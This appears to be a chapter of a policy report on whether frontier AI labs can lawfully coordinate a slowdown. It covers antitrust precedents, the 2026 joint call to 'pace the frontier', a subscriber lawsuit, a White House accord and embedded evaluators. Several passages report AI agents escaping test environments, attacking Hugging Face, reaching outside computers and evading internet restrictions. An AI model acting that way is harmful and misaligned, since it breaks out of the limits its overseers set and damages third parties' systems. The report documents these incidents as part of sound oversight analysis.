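Courts accept indirect evidence of a conspiracy because conspirators seldom sign an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain had written to eight film distributors, asking them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for certain films and stop showing those films in double bills. Each letter named all eight recipients. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the plan with one another, but they largely complied. The Supreme Court found that they had conspired, because each knew that the plan called for joint action and took part anyway.

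Similar behavior by rivals is not enough to support an antitrust claim unless the plaintiff can also point to facts that suggest an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers claimed that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. They cited a remark by the head of one company that entering a neighbor's territory might earn "a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory.

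Lawyers use the term "plus factors" for facts that suggest companies acting alike did so by agreement. These include private contact shortly before several companies change course, and conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone. Friendship between executives does not prove an agreement, but it gives them opportunities to talk. The second factor can count against a cautious laboratory. Giving up revenue from a finished model is good evidence that a company cares about safety, but if its rivals do the same that month, a plaintiff can argue that none of them would have given it up without an assurance from the others.

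Even a public offer to competitors can lead to enforcement action. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a conference call how his company would price its product if its only rival stopped undercutting it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Like the Valassis offer, this depends on what rivals do, although an offer to be careful is more sympathetic than an offer to raise prices.

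### Why safety is a weak defense

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price. A client had to choose an engineer first and discuss the fee afterward. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do hasty, cheap work and endanger the public.

The Supreme Court rejected this defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the Court did not need to decide whether low bids led to dangerous buildings. A defendant could argue that an agreement promoted competition, but not that competition itself was too dangerous.

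The case for pacing is uncomfortably similar, since it holds that racing makes companies careless and could kill people. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* collected unsigned opinions from competition experts. One expert thought the 1978 decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition, and doubted that the agencies were competent to do so.

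The government has also objected when rivals slowed their research together. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies had presented their cooperation as a joint effort against smog. They settled later that year without a trial and without admitting wrongdoing.

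Laboratories have some legal defenses for agreeing on restraint. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not the company's customers. A laboratory could also argue that customers want safe models and that common tests improve the product. This argument fits the law better because it concerns product quality rather than the harms of competition, but it supports shared testing more than it supports delay.

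### The Silicon Valley no-poaching agreements

From about 2005 to 2009, the heads of several rival technology companies agreed not to recruit one another's employees. This is the best evidence that such leaders can keep a promise of restraint, but the Justice Department considered the agreements illegal. The agreements mainly banned cold calls, which are approaches to people who have not applied for a job. Cold calls can raise pay even for employees who stay, because those employees learn what a competitor would offer.

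| Companies | Leaders | Tie between them |
|---|---|---|
| Lucasfilm and Pixar | George Lucas and Ed Catmull | Pixar had been a division of Lucasfilm until Steve Jobs bought it in 1986 |
| Apple and Google | Jobs and Eric Schmidt | Schmidt sat on Apple's board from 2006 to 2009 |
| Apple and Adobe | Jobs and Bruce Chizen | The companies had long done business together |
| Apple and Pixar | Jobs and Catmull | Jobs had run both companies until Disney bought Pixar in 2006 |
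| Google and Intel | Schmidt and Paul Otellini | Otellini sat on Google's board |
| Google and Intuit | Schmidt and Bill Campbell | Campbell, Intuit's chairman, advised Google and sat on Apple's board |

In an August 2014 order, Judge Lucy Koh, who heard the employees' lawsuit, described how the leaders enforced these agreements. In February 2005, Google was trying to hire members of Apple's Safari browser team. Jobs called Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and, by Brin's account, said that hiring even one of them "means war". Later that month, Campbell told Jobs that Schmidt had stopped the recruiting.

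That May, Jobs and Chizen agreed to a recruiting ban that covered all employees. Chizen had first wanted to protect only senior staff, but Jobs replied that Apple's recruiters would then be free to approach everyone else at Adobe.

In March 2007 Jobs complained to Schmidt that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple employee. Google's head of staffing promised to dismiss the recruiter within the hour. Schmidt sent Jobs an apology, which Jobs forwarded to Apple's head of personnel with a smiley face.

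The agreements met most of the conditions for a restraint network. The leaders could reach one another immediately, and they controlled their recruiters. Employees who got a forbidden call could report it, so violations were often detected within days, and the other company could retaliate by recruiting in return. Apple and Google kept their agreement even after they began competing over smartphones.

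The agreements not to hire each other's employees did not cover every rival. Steve Jobs of Apple proposed one to Edward Colligan, the head of Palm, in 2007 and hinted at a patent lawsuit, but Colligan refused and told him the proposal was "likely illegal". Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook refused a similar request from Google in 2008. Facebook went on hiring Google's employees, and in late 2010 Google announced a raise of at least 10 percent for its whole staff.

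The promises were also easier to keep than a promise to slow AI would be, because they let each company keep its own staff cheaply. The case therefore shows that personal ties can sustain a profitable restraint, but it's weaker evidence that they could sustain one that costs the companies billions of dollars.

On 24 September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar and announced a settlement the same day. The department considered the agreements automatically illegal, because they went further than any joint project between the companies required. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine, but promised not to make such agreements for five years. Lucasfilm accepted similar terms that December.

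Employees then sued for lost pay on behalf of a class of about 64,000 people. Their expert estimated the loss at roughly $3 billion, which the court could have tripled. Lucasfilm, Pixar and Intuit settled for $20 million. Koh rejected an offer of $324.5 million from the other four companies, reasoning that they would have to pay at least $380 million to match the earlier settlement. In 2015 she approved $415 million, or about $6,500 per person before legal fees.

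Much of the damaging evidence came from the leaders' own emails. In one, Otellini wrote that he and Schmidt had a "handshake" agreement and that he did not want it widely known. In another, Schmidt asked a colleague to pass on information about the arrangements orally, to avoid "a paper trail over which we can be sued later".

A pact between AI laboratories would have the same problem. Felstead points out that the features needed to make a pause effective (clear commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defection) would also prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. If the leaders left those features out to protect themselves in court, they would have to rely much more on trust.

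### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders of four laboratories endorsed a slowdown, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google. They filed in the Northern District of California, the federal court that had heard the no-poaching case. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs are from Florida and California and want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

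The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's essay of 12 September and the public replies by Altman, Musk and Hassabis amounted to an agreement to progress more slowly "than competition would otherwise produce". They claim that subscribers would get less for their money as a result. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the companies had no immediate comment.

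The complaint also cites a July statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). The statement helps the plaintiffs because it suggests that a company that did slow down was counting on the others to do the same.

Defendants in such cases usually first ask the judge to dismiss the complaint, and *Twombly* would be their best precedent. Four men who publicly say they like an idea have not necessarily promised one another anything. The plaintiffs could cite *Interstate Circuit*, since Amodei openly invited his competitors to act together and three of them answered the same day. But the cinema manager's letter set out exact terms, and the distributors put them into practice. In his essay, Amodei left the limits on speed to be worked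 out later and wrote that some of the coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

Harm may be even harder to prove. The plaintiffs would have to show that they received a worse model, or received it later, than they would have without the agreement. A company can always say that it delayed a particular model for its own reasons.

If the court doesn't dismiss the case, the plaintiffs can demand the leaders' private messages. A message arranging the replies before Amodei published would help the plaintiffs far more than the replies themselves. Friendship would be a disadvantage for the leaders here, because friends are more likely to have written to one another informally.

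The threat of such lawsuits also makes a promise harder to keep. In the invented example of the repeated game (6 a quarter for joint restraint, 10 for secret cheating, 3 for open racing), the promise just held with an effective discount factor of 0.855 and a lag of three quarters. Now suppose that belonging to the pact brings each company an expected legal cost of c per quarter. A secret cheat pays it too, until the others find out. Keeping the promise then pays only if

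6 − c ≥ 0.375 × (10 − c) + 0.625 × 3

which means that c can be at most 0.6. A legal cost of more than a tenth of what each company earns under restraint would be enough to break the promise.

### What laboratories can do without a waiver

The legal risk depends mostly on how firmly the laboratories commit themselves to one another. Felstead applies this to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. A court might automatically condemn a contract to stop, but if each laboratory decides for itself, there is no agreement to challenge.

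As a middle option, each laboratory could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and decide when work must pause. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. *Interstate Circuit* suggests that a court could still find an agreement between competitors who act through an intermediary.

| Step | Legal risk |
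|---|---|
| One laboratory slows down or delays a model alone | Little |
| A second laboratory sees this and independently does the same | Low, but higher if the leaders talked beforehand |
| Laboratories jointly ask the government for regulation | Little, because the Supreme Court protects joint lobbying |
| Laboratories share safety findings, but not prices or release plans | Fairly low |
| Laboratories test one another's unreleased models | Uncertain |
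| Laboratories hire one auditor who can order pauses | Substantial |
| Laboratories sign an agreement to pause | High |
| Laboratories obey a law that requires a pause | Little |

The main channel for sharing safety findings is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, but Felstead's November 2025 list of members did not include xAI. The forum runs a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. It has published very little about how the exchange works, so outsiders cannot tell how much the members share.

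Laboratories can share warnings through the forum without committing to act on them. That makes the forum fairly safe legally but of limited use to laboratories that want to slow down together. Some critics doubt that even sharing information is legally safe. A ProMarket article warned that an alliance of AI companies exchanging sensitive information and best practices risked violating Section 1.

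Lawyers disagree about how much the law prevents. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller argues that laboratories have more room for collective safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. But an article in Just Security contends that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts directly about security problems. Legal review can take so long that a busy researcher never asks for permission. If that is right, antitrust law weakens personal ties among researchers even where it would not forbid them to talk.

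The joint safety tests of 2025 covered only public models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, though the companies might equally have wanted to protect their trade secrets. Felstead also points out that OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it could have been illegal once OpenAI and that project worked out the terms.

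A company could reduce the uncertainty by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department expects to challenge a proposed plan. A law on joint research could also help, because it requires courts to weigh an agreement's effects on competition and limits damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked them to explicitly protect cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity.

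### Amodei's waiver and Altman's reply

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the laboratories or at least made them possible. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

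Amodei and Altman can both be right, because laboratories can already admit evaluators, publish their safety practices and warn one another about dangers. Agreeing on how fast to improve their models is legally riskier, and that is the part of pacing that most needs rivals to cooperate. Plaintiffs could also use Amodei's request as evidence that he knew about the legal problem, and Altman's reply as evidence that OpenAI meant to go ahead regardless.

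A waiver from the administration would offer only partial protection. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but their promise would not bind state attorneys general or customers like the four subscribers. The Defense Production Act, however, lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. To use it for a slowdown, the president would have to treat the slowdown as a matter of national defense. No American waiver would apply in Europe, where Article 101 of the EU's governing treaty lists limits on "technical development" among forbidden agreements, though it exempts some agreements that benefit consumers.

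Congress could give much fuller protection. In July 2026 Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the Senate. It would let companies share information about serious AI risks, including loss of human control and AI that dangerously improves itself. It would also let them jointly delay the development, training or release of AI without the Justice Department's approval, as long as they first notified the department in writing of the risk and the planned restriction.

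To rely on the protection, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served any other purpose. A slowdown that also saved the participating companies money on computing power could fail that test. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

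The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). Senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

The wider politics are unfavorable to an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under one. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and freedom from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But he does not seem to oppose all cooperation, since he voted in 2024 against withdrawing the old guidelines. The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors, according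 to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

People of different parties and professions share that suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, though it also proposes a structure for safety talks. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One noted that industries have often used safety to justify standards that shut out competitors.

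### Who should decide what is safe

The subscribers object to competitors replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", as well as to slower progress. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between the most powerful companies controlled its safety.

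This objection is serious because the leaders of a few companies would be deciding how much danger the rest of the world should accept. Voters did not elect Amodei or Altman and cannot remove them, and the leaders could choose rules that suited their own products. Customers who thought one laboratory too cautious, or not cautious enough, could no longer expect a rival to do better.

The practical reply is that private companies already make these decisions. The plaintiffs accept that a laboratory may slow down alone, but that is also a private decision about public safety, and it has less effect because rivals carry on. A law from Congress requiring laboratories to stop when a model passed a certain level of danger would be better, because elected officials would have set the limit and obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but thinks it the least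 likely in the near term. Blocking a private agreement in the meantime would leave the companies racing without giving the public any more say over the result.

That reply supports temporary, open agreements better than permanent or secret ones. If the laboratories published the terms, let outsiders check compliance and set an end date, critics could see whom the rules favored. The Senate bill would provide less openness because it would keep the companies' notices from the public, and subscribers might never learn why their next model was late.

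## The joint call to slow down in September 2026 and what followed

In the five months before the joint call, Anthropic and OpenAI had each held back a model and stopped some training on their own, so it takes some care to tell what the call added. The subscribers who sued in September 2026 regarded the call's four public statements as a pact to slow AI down.

### Mythos, Astra and Anthropic's offer

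In April Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its ability to hack computer systems. Through a program named Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

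Everyone else waited about two months for a similar model, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In the meantime, Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned by selling Mythos widely. That loss was fairly small, and a major attack by one of its customers would also have hurt its business.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and told the Trump administration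 that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and said that Astra required stronger safeguards.

OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed a model that was unusually good at hacking and later sold a similar one with extra safeguards. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic's example, but it did not need to, because its own framework had already committed it to pausing development at the Critical level (Fortune, 2026).

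In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if it could not control a model, Axios reported. In June it offered to slow down or pause if its main rivals verifiably did the same. It also planned to bring together governments, researchers and rival companies over the following months to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said the big companies were all joining a "hype train" about AI that improves itself.

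Amodei doubted that governments would move quickly. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Four years earlier, he wrote, AI could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and now it did most of the programming at the leading AI companies. If he was right that AI was advancing faster than governments could respond, an understanding among the companies might be the only restraint available in time.

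### The triggers

The break-in at Hugging Face did the most to change minds. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, was attacking Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), thousands of agents had hacked their way out of a test environment and hundreds had joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed incidents in which their own models had reached outside computers during tests.

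OpenAI paused some training for two weeks from late July, which Fortune called the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. The pause covered only high-risk training and testing of models that could run code or reach outside systems, while product work and most research continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. OpenAI said that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, though the incident had made them more urgent.

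Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one involving Claude Mythos 5. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company revealed this only at the start of September. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

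Politicians were becoming impatient too. In August, some members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, urging them to pause and "stop building machines that humans cannot control" (quoted in B360 Nepal).

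In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing mass extinction this decade at more than 10 percent, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said laboratories might need to slow down because AI was doing more of the research and becoming harder to monitor. With midterm elections less than eight weeks away, legislators begged the Speaker to keep the House in session so that they could act on AI.

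### What the four leaders said on 12 September

Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. He wrote that two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might be able to take over the entire internet by hijacking other people's computers to form a botnet.

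People had proposed a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thought it would have made little sense then. The models of that time could not deceive people or launch cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models show plenty of bad behavior to study. He therefore wanted companies to take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and to let outsiders confirm the results.

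He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company would admit an outside team to check its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

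- Coordination among democracies: companies would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law made this difficult.

- Global coordination: democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still.

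Three rivals answered within nine hours. Berkowitz gives the times:

| Eastern time | Leader | What he said | What he promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei | AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, whatever its rivals did |
| About 11 a.m. | Musk | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| 12:30 p.m. | Altman | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI |
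| 7 p.m. | Hassabis | The direction was correct, but "the details need working through" | Nothing |

Fortune also released its interview with Altman that day, in which he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026.

None of the four said how much his company would slow down, when the slowdown would start or which model it would hold back. Admitting the evaluators could help to verify a slowdown but would not itself slow development. Musk was free to promise more but did not, while Hassabis was in a poor position to do so because he had given up daily control of Gemini the month before.

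### Whether they arranged it beforehand

Four rivals agreed within nine hours, which raises the suspicion that some of them had spoken privately beforehand. Berkowitz reported no private contact in his account of the nine hours or in a same-day article, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). But leaders who had arranged their replies would have had good legal reasons not to disclose it.

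The timing is reasonably consistent with independent decisions. Altman gave his interview to Fortune on Friday, the day before the essay appeared, and was already delaying the stock market listing for safety work. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Altman's reply on Saturday, in which he said that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" inside OpenAI in recent weeks. Pachocki had spoken publicly about slowing down a few days earlier. Altman therefore already had a position and needed only an occasion to announce it, while Musk's reply was three words long and required no preparation.

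Altman's promise on evaluators is harder to explain, because letting outsiders work inside a secretive laboratory is a large step to approve in two and a half hours. OpenAI may have been considering it already, or its staff may have heard about Anthropic's plan. The two companies had certainly been in touch about related matters, since both had endorsed the employees' statement in July and OpenAI had helped word it. Anthropic had also said in June that it would invite rivals to discuss a slowdown. The two staffs were therefore probably in contact that summer, but there is no good evidence that the four leaders had arranged anything among themselves.

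### Trust, shock or fear of a crackdown

Personal trust explains little about who answered and when, and the pattern of replies was close to the opposite of what one would expect from friends. Hassabis, the one rival with whom Amodei had publicly said he could work things out, replied last and promised nothing. He may have needed Alphabet's permission to comment, so his delay alone would not mean much. But Altman, whom Amodei despises, gave the most concrete reply, and Musk and Altman, who had faced each other in court that spring, endorsed the same essay within about 90 minutes.

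Money gave Musk another reason to be polite, because Anthropic is a major customer of his data centers.

A shared shock explains the actions of Anthropic and OpenAI better than those of the other companies. Both had found their own models attacking other people's computers, and both had stopped some training weeks before the essay. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Yet Meta's Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, while Musk and Hassabis, whose companies are not on the list, supported one.

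Fear of regulation best explains the date of the joint call. The leaders made it at the end of the week in which Coxon's warning spread and Congress took notice, rather than in July or August, when the shock was fresh. Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal, and a company facing that possibility might prefer to announce a milder restraint of its own.

But a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would not have asked for as much of it as Anthropic did. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, followed the essay by calling for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. Anthropic may have hoped to influence the details, but such a law would still have limited its freedom.

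The most plausible account combines the last two explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI had concluded from the incidents that some slowing was necessary, and the political alarm made a public endorsement more attractive to everyone. Agreeing with Amodei committed his rivals to very little, because he had left the speed limits to be worked out later. Trust would have mattered more if he had asked each rival to stop a particular training run and rely on the others to do the same.

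### The White House accord

Trump had dismissed the warnings the day after the essay. On 29 September he nevertheless invited the companies to the White House, where he and six executives signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Altman was giving a speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Of the six, only Amodei and Musk had been among the four on 12 September.

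The accord calls for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its potential to help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
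3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements but leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the accord has no penalty for breaking it, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

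The accord covers more companies than the September statements did, including Meta, which had opposed a slowdown. But the four layers don't address speed, so a company could adopt all of them and still train models as fast as its computers allowed. The outside auditors might notice a dangerous model sooner, but they would have no agreed pace to compare the company's with.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The regular meetings may be the most useful part for a restraint network, because they give rivals who dislike one another a reason to keep talking, with the president's approval.

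### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October, less than five weeks after Amodei's promise, that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said that it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions.

In mid-November, about two months after the joint call, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

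These are the clearest promises from 12 September that anyone has kept. They also bring a pact somewhat closer, because METR now has people inside both companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI ever agree on a pace, the same organization could check both, so neither Amodei nor Altman would have to take the other's word. For now, METR can compare each company only with that company's own commitments. Confidentiality will also limit what METR's staff can tell either company about the other.

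The quality of the access will matter more than the announcement. An evaluator limited to an agreed scope may miss a training run outside it. OpenAI's right to request delays could also lengthen the detection lag when a quick report would be most valuable.

### OpenAI's second pause and delayed listing

OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models in late September. On 20 September an agent that was not supposed to have internet access had found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and said training would stay paused until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. Kahn took the escape as a sign that the improvements OpenAI had made since July were not enough.

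According to 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned the training run and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. ChatGPT and the paid service for developers kept running.

This pause meant abandoning a run, which wasted computing power and time. It began less than two weeks after Altman endorsed pacing, but OpenAI would probably have paused anyway, since it had reacted in much the same way to the July attack, before anyone had called for a joint slowdown.

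Altman has also kept his word about delaying OpenAI's stock market listing. Basu reported that Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". Safety was probably not the only reason, so the delay is weaker evidence of restraint than the abandoned run.

Despite the pauses, OpenAI did not slow its product business. On the day of the White House meeting, it presented products that would let AI act for longer and more independently, including a new personal assistant. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the pauses were partly a remedy for the company's own haste.

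### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which turned the September plan into an outline for a law. At a minimum, he wanted companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier development and limit how fast AI could improve itself. He proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, which gave other companies a specific delay to accept or reject.

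Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already taken some first steps toward following the framework voluntarily and hoped to formalize them over time. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz agreed with much of the proposed law but not with Amodei's "Race to the Top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he objects that a company which races to superintelligence while also racing to be responsible encourages its rivals to do both. He thinks this is a bad result because he believes even the most responsible company is not nearly careful enough. He adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes does not.

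OpenAI has been slower to turn its agreement into detailed proposals. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supported combining collective action by the laboratories with government measures to change their incentives and help with monitoring. The paper made specific proposals on cybersecurity, but OpenAI said only that it would share its proposals on pacing "soon". Two days after Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI also wanted to pace.

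### What the companies held back

The main acts of restraint by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 look like this:

| Company | What it held back | When | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General access to Mythos Preview | From April | The model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Some training and testing | Two weeks from late July | Security after the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Two incidents during tests |
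| OpenAI | Development and release of Astra | From August | Possible "Critical" hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | From late September | An agent's escape from a test environment |

Four of the five cases of restraint began before the joint call, and the fifth had a separate cause. In each case, the company was responding to something it had found in its own models. None depended on a rival's promise, so they are better evidence that individual companies can restrain themselves than that their leaders can restrain one another.

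Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear in the table. When Anthropic revealed its pause in September, Nolan described it as only the second of the leading laboratories to do so. Those three companies may have had less reason to stop, or may have disclosed less.

### Whether the pace fell

By December the strongest models on sale were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Meta had introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October, exactly a month after the call. The new models were also much more capable than those of the spring:

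| Test | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test whose tasks people can solve (standard setup) | Under 1% for the best models in March | 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| OpenAI research tasks that take a person two to four hours | Agents completed 23% unaided in March | 46% in October |
| The UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network | GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, as reported in December |

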